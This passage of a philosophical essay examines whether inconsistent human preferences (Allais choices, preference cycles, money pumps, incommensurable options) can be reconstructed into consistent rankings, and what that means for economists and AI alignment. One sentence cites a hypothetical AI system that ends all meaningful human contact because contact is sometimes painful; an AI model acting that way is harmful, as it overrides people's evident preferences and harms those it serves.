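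A second experiment raises the same problem. Workers chose a snack that would arrive a week later, and those who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a chocolate bar instead of an apple. The time of delivery did not affect this result. People tend to be hungrier in the late afternoon, which makes the appeal of chocolate more vivid. Hunger may have distorted the afternoon choices, but people who have just eaten may also be bad at imagining how much they would enjoy chocolate.

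Better reasoning won't necessarily settle such cases. Infante and colleagues argue this using an imaginary cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but unlimited intelligence, memory and self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But if Joe's values don't determine how to weigh health against enjoyment, SuperReasoner can't work out from this which to choose. He will still feel drawn to whatever is at the front, and taking it breaks no rule of reasoning. His choices can therefore depend on the display just as much as Joe's do.

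If rationality required a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner could adopt one arbitrarily. That ranking would be consistent, but it would be odd to say Joe had preferred it all along.

### Purifying the Allais answers

In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker published the most detailed version of purification in this debate. They imagine a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor first fits the answers to cumulative prospect theory, a model of choice in which people treat a probability p as if it were some other number, w(p). The doctor then replaces each w(p) with p, removes a similar adjustment for losses, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility.

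The Allais answers show what this does. Let u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1, and suppose that w(0.10) = 0.19, w(0.11) = 0.20, w(0.99) = 0.91 and w(1) = 1. The model values the four gambles as follows:

- F₁: w(1) = 1
- G₁: w(0.99) − w(0.10) + w(0.10) u(500) = 0.72 + 0.19 u(500)
- F₂: w(0.11) = 0.20
- G₂: w(0.10) u(500) = 0.19 u(500)

Someone with these values gives the usual answers, F₁ and G₂, whenever u(500) is between about 1.05 and 1.47. In general, the usual answers are possible only if w(1) − w(0.99) is larger than w(0.11) − w(0.10). This seems realistic, because the difference between a 99 per cent chance and certainty feels bigger than the difference between 10 and 11 per cent.

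Now take two patients who both give the usual answers, one with u(500) = 1.08 and the other with u(500) = 1.20:

| Gamble | First patient, fitted | First patient, purified | Second patient, fitted | Second patient, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F₁ | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| G₁ | 0.925 | 0.998 | 0.948 | 1.010 |
| F₂ | 0.200 | 0.110 | 0.200 | 0.110 |
| G₂ | 0.205 | 0.108 | 0.228 | 0.120 |

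After purification, the first patient's choices are F₁ and F₂, the pair Savage settled on, and the second patient's are G₁ and G₂. Both patients originally made the same two choices, so the doctor's conclusion about which choice was a mistake depends on utilities estimated from their other answers.

Infante and colleagues object that the two patients may not have made the mistake this method corrects. The method treats the difference between w(p) and p as an error about probability, but the survey told both patients the probabilities. If asked how likely a 1 per cent outcome was, they would surely have said 1 per cent. They chose as if they were maximising expected utility with false beliefs, but that doesn't show that they reasoned this way. Bleichrodt and colleagues acknowledge that it is controversial whether people have true underlying preferences, but they defend their assumptions as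 the best available when someone has to decide using rough data.

Savage's own reasoning doesn't establish that he discovered a preference he already had either. When he considered the question about the eleven tickets, he formed a third judgement, which conflicted with one of his first two, and he trusted it most. He was entitled to do so, but someone else might have felt more confident about the original answers. His change of mind shows that a person who accepts expected utility can settle on consistent preferences.

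### Hausman's reply

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, agrees that people have no inner rational agents but denies that purification needs them. He distinguishes three criticisms of purification: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that we have little evidence about them, and that policy should help people choose for themselves instead. His counterexample is someone who cares about his health and appearance, sometimes binges on sugar, and deeply regrets it afterwards. We can infer from these facts that he would choose fruit over cake if he were fully rational, without supposing that an inner agent has already weighed everything up.

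Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), adds detail to the case. Their Joe cares about his health and appearance but also about small pleasures. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but he thinks life should include some spontaneity. In the cafeteria, hungry and looking at a cake, he decides that this is a time for pleasure. Later, in front of a mirror and no longer hungry, he regrets it. But if he had forgotten his wallet and could afford only fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake while he was still in the cafeteria.

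Hausman's argument works only if we trust Joe in front of the mirror more than Joe in the cafeteria. We could ask Joe which of the two is closer to his true self, but his answer may also depend on where we ask him. Infante and colleagues conclude that we have no general reason to expect context-independent preferences to exist.

Regret can still be useful evidence. If Joe's regret about eating cake persisted everywhere, even in the cafeteria as he picked up the cake, he would be much more like a person with a consistent preference and weak self-control. The criticism is strongest when his regrets change with his surroundings as much as his choices do.

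Hausman has also defended consistency as a simplification. According to Thoma's *Reply to Hausman* (2023), he concedes that the constraints of decision theory are idealisations. An idealisation can still be useful. Someone who has spent weeks choosing between four cars may rank them almost the same way every day, and a consistent ranking then describes her well, much better than any ranking describes Ana.

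### Consistency without an inner agent

A later defence, Beck's (2023) *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, replaces the inner agent with a hypothetical person. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which depends on how someone arrived at their attitudes, from structural rationality, which depends only on whether those attitudes fit together. On the structural account, Joe's purified preferences are those of an imaginary Joe whose attitudes fit together but are otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's. This extends minimal revision to beliefs and intentions, and it requires no claims about how Joe's mind works.

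Looking for the fewest changes that would make someone consistent can still produce ties. Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. He can become consistent with a single change, either by choosing fruit or by giving up his intention to stay healthy. Beck would break the tie with other evidence about welfare, such as the fact that good health usually makes people's lives go better. That approach makes sense for an economist who wants to know what is good for Joe and treats his preferences as evidence about that. But this evidence is about people in general, so it doesn't show that Joe himself preferred fruit.

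Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, explains why even a firm commitment to consistency doesn't solve the problem. Her example is a person choosing between three flats:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | small | medium | close |
| D | medium | short | far |
| E | large | long | medium |

When comparing two flats, this person prefers the one with more advantages. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature, so her preferences form a cycle. If rationality requires transitivity, she ought to change at least one of these preferences. But she may have no view about how much commuting a larger flat is worth, and then neither the requirement nor her desires determine which preference she should change.

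Thoma calls it a fallacy to conclude that, because someone ought to have precise preferences, we can already measure her welfare precisely. Several precise rankings may be equally permissible, and none is the right one for her until she settles on it. Similarly, someone who makes the inconsistent Allais choices can become consistent by taking less risk or by taking more, and there may be no psychological fact about which better reflects their attitude to risk.

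This criticism is harder to answer than the one about the inner agent, because one can make it while accepting that consistency is a requirement and that people have desires we could learn about. It does not apply to someone who has precise desires and has merely misjudged an option, since that person does have a consistent preference to recover.

### Preferences that form when someone asks

If people don't always have a preference ready, they must produce one when asked. Thoma notes that decision scientists often think of preferences as constructed on the spot, a view she links to the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic.

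One reason to doubt that people have a consistent preference to recover is that different ways of asking can reverse a person's preference. Suppose someone chooses an 80 per cent chance of 10 dollars over a 20 per cent chance of 40 dollars. Asked to price each gamble separately, she says 7 dollars for the first and 9 for the second. So she ranks the first gamble higher when choosing but lower when pricing. Experimenters have found systematic reversals of this kind. Choosing and pricing seem to involve different mental operations, and neither is obviously the biased one. That makes it hard to follow Hausman's suggestion that we discover people's preferences by asking in an unbiased way.

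*Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (Sugden, 2005) describes an experiment by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec in which an irrelevant number influenced how much people asked to be paid. Participants listened to an annoying noise and then considered whether they would hear it again for a sum made from the first three digits of their social security number ($3.56 for a number beginning with 356). They then stated the lowest payments they would accept for listening to the noise for various lengths of time, knowing that their answers could lead to real payments. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60 per cent more than those with numbers below it.

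The participants had heard the noise and knew where the first sum had come from, so they weren't missing any relevant information. No single answer would look irrational, either. One hypothetical participant might ask for $3.55 and another for $5.76, and both could ask for more when the noise lasted longer. Each would have perfectly consistent preferences, even though an arbitrary number had helped to set them. Consistency is therefore poor evidence that a preference existed before we asked about it.

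People can choose inconsistently even if their preferences are fixed rather than constructed as they choose. Sugden reports that people who face the same choice twice within a few minutes answer differently about 25 per cent of the time. People with fixed preferences would also answer differently at this rate if they made random mistakes about 15 per cent of the time, since 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 is roughly 0.25. Some economists also hold that people discover their underlying preferences as they gain experience. Some inconsistencies do become less common with practice, but others persist.

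People don't construct their preferences from nothing, either. Ana would presumably take a job that was both more interesting and better paid, however anyone described it. To keep such preferences without inventing others, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel have proposed accepting only those that hold in every context. Suppose a student values the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $7.12 as a seller. She prefers the mug in both roles if offered less than $3.12, and the money in both if offered more than $7.12. For prices in between, their basic rule ascribes no preference to her. This avoids the precision fallacy but doesn't help someone who has to decide for her at $5.

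### Building a consistent set

Infante and colleagues don't object to making someone's preferences consistent, as long as we don't claim to be discovering them. They call this regularisation, and compare it to fitting people into a model of unemployment in which every job seeker has one home. Some people have two homes and others have none, so an economist using the model has to assign them to places somewhat arbitrarily. This may be sensible, but nobody would say the economist had discovered where those people truly live.

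In a discussion of Stuart Armstrong's research agenda, one reader argued that a person is a cluster of atoms and has preferences only relative to some model that describes those atoms more abstractly. On this view, once we have chosen the model and the procedure for inferring values, there are no "actual preferences" left to check the result against, so we should aim to model people as they want us to model them. The reader found this liberating but worried about how it would sound to the public. Armstrong suggested saying that people have no actual *consistent* preferences, and that an AI system would look for a good approximation that covered their contradictions and uncertainties.

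The reader thinks that all preferences depend on a model, whereas Armstrong's claim, as worded, is only that people don't have consistent ones. On his view, we can discover people's partial preferences, but we have to build the utility function that combines them.

The reader's argument also proves less than it seems to. A room's temperature exists only in a description more abstract than one of individual atoms, but a thermometer can still measure it incorrectly. We trust thermometers partly because different kinds agree. Similarly, if every reasonable way of modelling Ana produced the same ranking, it would hardly matter that the ranking depended on having some model, but reasonable methods produce different rankings for her.

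Methods for inferring preferences can disagree even about consistent people when the situation is unfamiliar. In the discussion under *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, Charlie Steiner compares wanting to be healthy with wanting to preserve a particular description of one's body. Today the two preferences lead to much the same choices, but only someone with the first might be happy to become a cyborg. A record of present choices doesn't determine how to extend them to new situations, so the model and the inference procedure have to.

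### What a mistaken reconstruction would be

Even if reconstruction builds preferences, its result can be wrong. If a woman has homes in Leeds and York, an economist could acceptably assign her to either city, but assigning her to Paris would be a mistake. A reconstruction can fail in a similar way by contradicting preferences that the person holds in every context. Armstrong's example is an AI system that ends all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful. Most people want to avoid pain, but they would also reject total loneliness, so this is a failure even if many different utility functions would have been adequate.

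A reconstruction can also be wrong about why someone wants something. Suppose a man wants to date a particular woman only because he mistakenly thinks it would make him happy and respected. A reconstruction that recorded the relationship itself as his goal would be wrong, and more information could reveal the error. Armstrong's procedure would instead record preferences for happiness and respect, and a system that followed them would steer him away from her.

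Predictive success is a less useful test. Ana's threshold rule predicts all three of her judgements, while a ranking can predict at most two, so someone who cared only about accuracy would not give her a ranking. Ranking her jobs needs some other purpose, such as helping her choose one.

For that purpose, the rankings P, Q, R and Q, R, P might both be acceptable suggestions, but it would be a mistake to tell Ana that she had really wanted one of them from the start. If she later settles on Q, R, P and stands by it, an adviser who still ranks P first will be wrong about her preferences, but this doesn't show that the ranking was wrong before she decided.

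## Whether preferences should be made consistent, and by the smallest change

Even if reconstruction builds a ranking that Ana didn't have before, she might have reason to accept it. That depends on whether her preferences ought to be consistent, whether the smallest change is the right way to achieve this, and whether the result has any authority over her or people who act for her. Someone could accept one of these claims and reject the others.

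### How a money pump works

The usual argument for consistency is that people with cyclic preferences will pay to end up where they started. The first published example, from 1955, is much like Ana's. An academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) retells it with a dean who charges $20 for each swap. After three swaps, the academic has the original contract back and is $60 poorer.

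This works only on people who don't look ahead. Suppose Ana holds job P, and a stranger will offer her R for P, then Q for R, and finally P⁻ for Q, where P⁻ is job P with 100 a year less pay. If she knows the offers in advance, she can work backwards. She would trade Q for P⁻ at the end, so accepting Q means ending up with P⁻. She prefers R to P⁻, so she accepts R, declines Q, and loses nothing.

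Gustafsson therefore defends a version that works on people with foresight. Ana again holds P and knows what is coming:

1. She can take P⁻, which ends the offers, or decline and hear the second offer.
2. She can take Q, which ends the offers, or decline and hear the third.
3. She can take R or keep P.

At the third offer she would take R, so her second choice is really between Q and R, and she would take Q. Her first choice is then between P⁻ and Q, and she takes P⁻. She has given up 100 a year to stay in a job she could have kept at full pay by declining every offer. If her pay threshold is 5,000, the same reasoning would lead her to accept any cut of up to 2,000.

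One might object that Ana would reach the third offer only after choices that this reasoning calls irrational, so why should she expect to be rational when she gets there? Gustafsson needs to assume only that she stays rational, and trusts herself to, at offers she can reach without an irrational choice:

1. Suppose she could reach all three offers that way. She would take R at the third, so it would be irrational to decline Q at the second. But then she couldn't have reached the third without an irrational choice.
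2. Suppose she could reach the second offer that way, but not the third. Declining the second must then be irrational, so she would take Q. Knowing this, she should take P⁻ at the first offer. But then it was irrational to decline the first, and she couldn't have reached the second that way either.
3. So it is irrational to decline the first offer.

The argument also assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free, and that only the options still open should affect a choice. Finally, it assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force someone to act irrationally in even one possible situation. Gustafsson thinks Ana can't reply that she will never meet such a stranger, because whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck.

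If the argument succeeds, it shows that something is wrong with the pattern of Ana's preferences, but not which of the three she should change. It therefore doesn't support any particular ranking.

### Declining the trades

Ana could decide at the start to decline every offer and stick to that decision, which philosophers call resolute choice. But at the third offer she has P, could have R, and prefers R, so Gustafsson asks how she manages to refuse. If she still prefers R, she is acting against everything she cares about at that moment. If making the plan has changed her preference to P, she avoids the money pump by giving up her cyclic preferences, which is what defenders of the money-pump argument wanted her to do.

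She might instead prefer "P, having kept to my plan" to "R, having broken it". Gustafsson thinks this is irrational too. She made the plan to avoid paying for P, but the alternative to P is now R, which she likes better, and her reason for the plan no longer applies.

Resolute choosers can answer that a rational person judges a whole course of action rather than each step separately. Sometimes the past clearly matters. In a well-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she wants to decide by tossing a coin. Once the coin lands in Abigail's favour, she prefers to give the treat to Abigail. Gustafsson argues that giving it to Benjamin would now be unfair, so the outcome is different. This allows people to care about a fair coin toss but not about a plan they have made, which requires a judgement about what people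 may reasonably care about, as did Broome's limit on re-describing options.

### Whether the loss gives Ana a reason to change

It isn't obvious why Ana should mind losing the money. She prefers P to P⁻, but she also prefers P⁻ to Q, Q to R and R to P, so a chain of her preferences puts P⁻ above P. Why should she revise the chain rather than the single comparison?

An inconsistency in one preference can spread to others. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and one dollar, and also between an apple and two dollars. They could sell an apple for two dollars and buy it back for one, or do the reverse and lose a dollar, without minding either trade. If indifference is transitive, they are also indifferent between having more money and having less. They then have no basis for counting the lost dollar as a loss, or for preferring consistency to inconsistency.

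But this conclusion relies on transitivity, which inconsistent people violate. Ana can refuse to combine her preferences into a chain and still say that P⁻ is worse than P. She has good reason to trust that comparison, because P⁻ is the same job with less pay, whereas each link in the chain trades one thing she values for another. So she has a reason to avoid paying for P, but it is less clear that she needs a complete ranking when nobody is offering her trades.

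### Options that resist ranking

Completing a ranking raises a different objection. Ana couldn't rank job P against job S, which was in another country, and she still couldn't when P paid an extra 500 a year. The philosopher Joseph Raz regarded this insensitivity to small improvements as a mark of incommensurability. Ruth Chang has argued that such options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. On both views, an arrow from P to S would record a preference that Ana doesn't have. Jean-Paul Sartre described a choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country. A method that counts adding the missing arrow as one small change doesn't distinguish this dilemma from a question someone forgot to answer.

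Gustafsson argues that gaps can cost money too. Let P⁻⁻ be job P with 200 a year less, and S⁻ be job S with 100 less. Suppose that Ana can't rank any version of P against any version of S. She holds P and knows that she will get up to four offers:

1. She can take P⁻ or decline.
2. She can take P⁻⁻ or decline.
3. She can take S or decline.
4. She can take S⁻ or keep P.

Accepting any offer ends the sequence. At the fourth offer, she has no preference and might accept or decline. Declining S at the third offer therefore risks leaving her with S⁻ and can't get her anything she prefers to S, so Gustafsson thinks she should take S. At the second offer, she chooses between P⁻⁻ and S, and again might choose either. Declining the first offer therefore risks leaving her with P⁻⁻ and can't get her anything she prefers to P⁻. She therefore takes P⁻, which means paying to keep P.

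This argument is weaker than the one against cycles. Ana could plan to decline all four offers and keep to the plan unless she prefers to break it. She never prefers to break it, so unlike a resolute person with cyclic preferences, she never has to act against a preference. Gustafsson accepts that his argument would fail if rationality required people to keep such plans. He denies that it does, because he sees nothing irrational in taking S⁻ at the fourth offer. But if Ana knows she always keeps such plans, it is hard to see why she should pay 100 a year to protect herself from breaking one.

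Gustafsson's version of completeness is fairly undemanding. Ana needn't have a ranking ready for every pair of jobs, as long as she would arrive at one if she compared them, just as a calculator can work out sums whose answers it doesn't store. However, she has compared P with S and still can't rank them. Even if this is irrational, nothing in the argument favours P or S, so an adviser who ranks them for her is supplying the preference.

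Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject expected utility theory as a standard for people and AI systems. They argue that a rational agent needn't comply with it, and that complying isn't enough for rationality, because the theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and a single utility number can hide that some values are incommensurable. Their alternatives include partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked, and utilities with several components.

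This would allow Ana to leave P and S unranked, but it wouldn't resolve her cycle, since a partial order can have gaps but not cycles. If we scored each of her original jobs on interest and pay, and ranked one job above another only when it did at least as well on both, we would rank none of them. That avoids inventing a preference but discards all three she stated.

### Spectrum cases

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels challenge transitivity with cases that form a long spectrum. One such spectrum starts with a year of agony, and each later pain is 5 per cent milder than the one before but lasts twice as long. After ninety steps, the pain has less than 1 per cent of its original intensity but lasts over 10²⁷ years. Each step seems to make things worse, yet many people think that a mild ache, however long it lasts, is better than a year of agony.

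As Sugden notes, one might argue that transitivity is part of the concept of value. The same claim about preference is much less plausible, since whether someone's preferences are transitive seems to be a matter of fact. Temkin and Rachels hold that even "better than" need not be transitive.

Gustafsson's money pump works for cycles of any length, and he uses it to dismiss a similar puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn. Quinn's "self-torturer" accepts a long series of payments, each for an increase in pain too small to notice, and ends up in so much pain that he would return all the money to escape it. But if "better than" were cyclic, people who judged the value of each option correctly would have cyclic preferences. The money pump could then exploit someone who had made no mistake, which is a reason to think that rationality can depend on luck.

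The ninety steps and the final comparison form a cycle of 91 judgements. Reversing any one of them leaves a consistent ranking, so 91 rankings tie for nearest to the original judgements. Counting changes therefore doesn't favour reversing the judgement about the long ache, though that judgement seems easier to doubt because nobody can imagine 10²⁷ years.

### Smallest by which measure?

Suppose Ana does want to be consistent and to change as little as possible. Reversing any one of her three judgements is enough, so three rankings tie. Now suppose one of the employers has two identical vacancies, one on the second floor and one on the third. Ana very slightly prefers the higher floor, and her other judgements apply equally to both vacancies. If we list them as separate options, the tie disappears:

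| Job listed as two options | Judgement to reverse | Nearest ranking |
|---|---|---|
| P | Q over R | R, P, Q |
| Q | R over P | P, Q, R |
| R | P over Q | Q, R, P |

Splitting a job doubles the number of judgements that involve it, so the smallest change is to reverse the one judgement that doesn't involve it. By choosing which job to split, we can make any of the three tied rankings win. Adding jobs T and O also changed the result, but those were new jobs. Splitting a job changes only the list, and Ana still faces the same work at the same pay.

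We could agree to ignore trivial differences such as the floor, but someone has to decide what is trivial. Sugden similarly argues that transitivity has content only because economists have conventions about what counts as an option.

The smallest change also depends on whether we count changes to Ana's judgements or to her rule. Her rule is to take the more interesting job unless the other pays more by over some threshold. Raising the threshold to 6,000 gives the ranking P, Q, R, and lowering it to just under 3,000 gives R, Q, P. No threshold gives Q, R, P or R, P, Q. If her threshold is 5,000, the smallest adjustment is to raise it by 1,000, which gives P, Q, R. If it is 4,000, the smallest is to lower it by just over 1,000, which gives R, Q, P. That ranking reverses two of her judgements, so it wasn't among the nearest when we counted changes to judgements. Her three judgements fit both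 thresholds, so we can't tell from them which adjustment is smaller.

### Rott's criticism of minimal change

Logicians who study belief revision often say their theories rest on the principle of changing beliefs as little as possible. Rott argues in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* that the theories don't follow this principle and that it is hard even to state. He considers someone who accepts all the logical consequences of their beliefs and then learns something that contradicts one of them.

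For example, Ben believes that the café is closed, and then finds it open. He could revise his beliefs by also concluding that it serves soup, or he could have no view about soup. Having no view looks like the smaller change, but it requires him to give up an old belief, "the café is closed or it serves soup", which followed from its being closed. Concluding that it serves soup preserves that belief but adds a new one, "the café is open and serves soup".

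Each revision therefore differs from Ben's old beliefs in a way that the other doesn't. Rott proves this is true of any two revisions that contradict an earlier belief, as long as both are consistent and include all their consequences. So if one revision is smaller than another only when its changes are a proper part of the other's, every revision is minimal. We could then choose any of them, or keep only what they all share, which leaves just the new information and its consequences.

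Counting Ana's reversed judgements avoids this result because we count only the items on a short list and ignore everything that follows from them. But the choice of list then matters more, and we saw when we split a job how much that choice can affect the outcome.

Rott also criticises the principle that people should give up their least entrenched beliefs. Suppose Ana believes that a job isn't in London and that it pays well. She is less sure of the pay than of the location, and surest of all that it would pay well if it were in London. Then she learns that it is in London. On the standard theory, she still believes that it pays well but gives up "if it pays well, it isn't in London". This is sensible, since she held that conditional firmly only because she was sure about the location. But it conflicts with the principle, because the conditional was more entrenched than her belief about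 the pay.

Repeated small changes can also go wrong. In an example Rott takes from Darwiche and Pearl, someone learns that Fred is a bird, then that Fred is red, and finally that Fred isn't a bird. If each step changes the person's beliefs, and how firmly they hold them, as little as possible, the last step also removes the belief that Fred is red. This happens because the person holds each new belief only weakly, so a later conflict can easily remove it. A questioner who revised someone's preferences this way during a long interview might discard recent answers that had nothing to do with the latest conflict.

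Rott's argument is about what existing theories do, and he takes no position on whether people should be conservative about their beliefs. A defender of small changes can therefore accept his results and look for a better reason to keep changes small.

### Small changes as a form of respect

One such reason is that the judgements belong to the person. Someone who reconstructs Ana's preferences should not replace a judgement they could have kept, and a rule of minimal change limits how far they can substitute their own views for hers. The rule also leaves a person's ranking unchanged if it is already consistent.

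This is a good reason to require a justification for each change, but not to prefer the revision with the fewest changes. A man might have one firm judgement that he would never betray a friend and ten weak ones about restaurants. Reversing the first is a single change, but he would probably much rather revise the other ten. Respecting him requires knowing what matters to him, which we can't learn by counting judgements. It helps to weight his judgements by strength or rank them by entrenchment, provided the weights and rankings come from him. When several revisions tie, we can respect him by asking him to choose.

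A person may also want a large change. Participants in a study by Horne and colleagues lost confidence in a general moral principle because of a single case. If someone has rejected a principle after careful thought, it would be disrespectful to restore it to save a few other judgements, however small the resulting change.

### Why corrected preferences should count

Suppose we have a consistent set of preferences for Ana that differs from her actual ones. Why should anyone follow it? In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raises a general version of this question for philosophers who think that what is good for people, or what they have reason to do, depends on their own attitudes. He says in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* that these philosophers rarely let all our actual responses count, and instead give a special role to certain responses, such as those we would have if we were better informed.

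Enoch compares this to checking a watch. We make sure the battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a weak battery could make the watch wrong. But if the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct, and we would not have that reason to change the battery. Similarly, if Ana's preferences determine which job is better for her, it is unclear what we are correcting when we improve them.

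One reply is that ideal conditions can matter even when something depends on our responses. For example, perhaps being red is just a matter of looking red to people with normal sight in good light. Another reply is that someone with false information doesn't really want what they choose. If Ana prefers P only because its advertisement exaggerated how interesting the work is, taking P won't give her what she wanted.

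The reply about false information is convincing for mistakes of fact, but not for inconsistency. Ana may know everything relevant about all three jobs and still have cyclic preferences. Making her preferences consistent wouldn't help them reflect the jobs more accurately.

Someone who thinks there is an independent fact about which job is best for Ana can accept Enoch's comparison and say that her cycle must contain an error. But removing the cycle may not correct the error. Suppose the best job for her is R, followed by Q and then P. Then only her judgement that R is better than P is correct. If we reverse that judgement to get the ranking P, Q, R, she becomes consistent, but all three of her judgements are wrong.

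### Valuing opportunity instead

Sugden proposes that economists stop looking for corrected preferences and value people's opportunities to act on the preferences they have. He illustrates this with Joe, who can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000 and can later sell it back for £9. When Joe is unhappy, he likes risk and values the ticket at more than £11, but when he is happy he values it at less than £9. He can't predict his moods, and each is equally likely. If he buys the ticket while unhappy and sells it while happy, he loses £2.

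We could prevent this loss by stopping Joe from selling, or by stopping him from buying. Unhappy Joe would like a ban on selling, and happy Joe would like a ban on buying. If we average their utilities, one of the bans always ranks highest, above leaving Joe free to do both, whatever weight we give each mood. The same is true if Joe identifies with one mood and disowns the other.

Sugden thinks Joe can reasonably value that freedom most. He bought when he wanted to buy and later sold when he wanted to sell, and he needn't disown either choice. Under Sugden's formal rule, one set of opportunities is at least as good as another if, for every option in the second, the first has one that is at least as good according to every preference Joe might have. If he has bought a ticket, being able to sell or keep it is better than having to keep it, because in some moods he would rather sell. So full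 freedom is better than a ban on selling, which is better than a ban on buying.

Joe loses money much as the victim of a money pump does, but Gustafsson needn't call him irrational. Gustafsson's argument applies to people who know what will happen and whose preferences stay the same throughout, while Joe's preferences change in ways he can't foresee. Gustafsson and Sugden disagree more directly about Ana. Gustafsson would consider her cycle irrational even if nobody exploited it, whereas Sugden would let her act on her preferences and bear the consequences.

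Sugden allows exceptions, such as a person who enjoys drinking but might support a law against making serious decisions while drunk. But he thinks such cases are unusual, and that people can expect their preferences to change without wanting to disown any of them. This standard is more useful to someone designing a market than to someone giving advice. It requires us to leave all three jobs open to Ana, but doesn't settle which one to recommend if she asks. It also doesn't help a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient.

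### Whether a person can reject the result

Many people would reject a machine's account of what they want. Armstrong treats this mainly as a practical obstacle for an AI system, but if people have no consistent preferences until someone constructs them, their rejection is also an objection to the system's authority to say what they want. Someone who disputes a thermometer reading can be wrong, because they have a temperature whatever they believe. But if Ana rejects a ranking that a system constructed from her contradictory answers, she can't be proved wrong by an earlier ranking, because she didn't have one.

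She can still be wrong about what a job involves or what she said last week, and an adviser can point out such mistakes. The adviser can also explain that her preferences form a cycle and show her what she would give up with each way of breaking it. If she understands all this and still rejects the ranking, the adviser has no further evidence that it is hers. If the adviser subtly manipulated her into accepting it, her agreement would not be evidence that the ranking is hers.

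Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would base an AI assistant's duties on the standards of a good assistant rather than on a person's preferences, which change over time and depend on context. They propose that the people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good assistant would presumably ask Ana before acting on a disputed ranking, and would leave her free to change her mind. The unconscious patient's doctor can't ask, so a reconstruction from the patient's earlier answers may be the best guide available. But if the patient wakes up and disagrees, the doctor should follow the patient.
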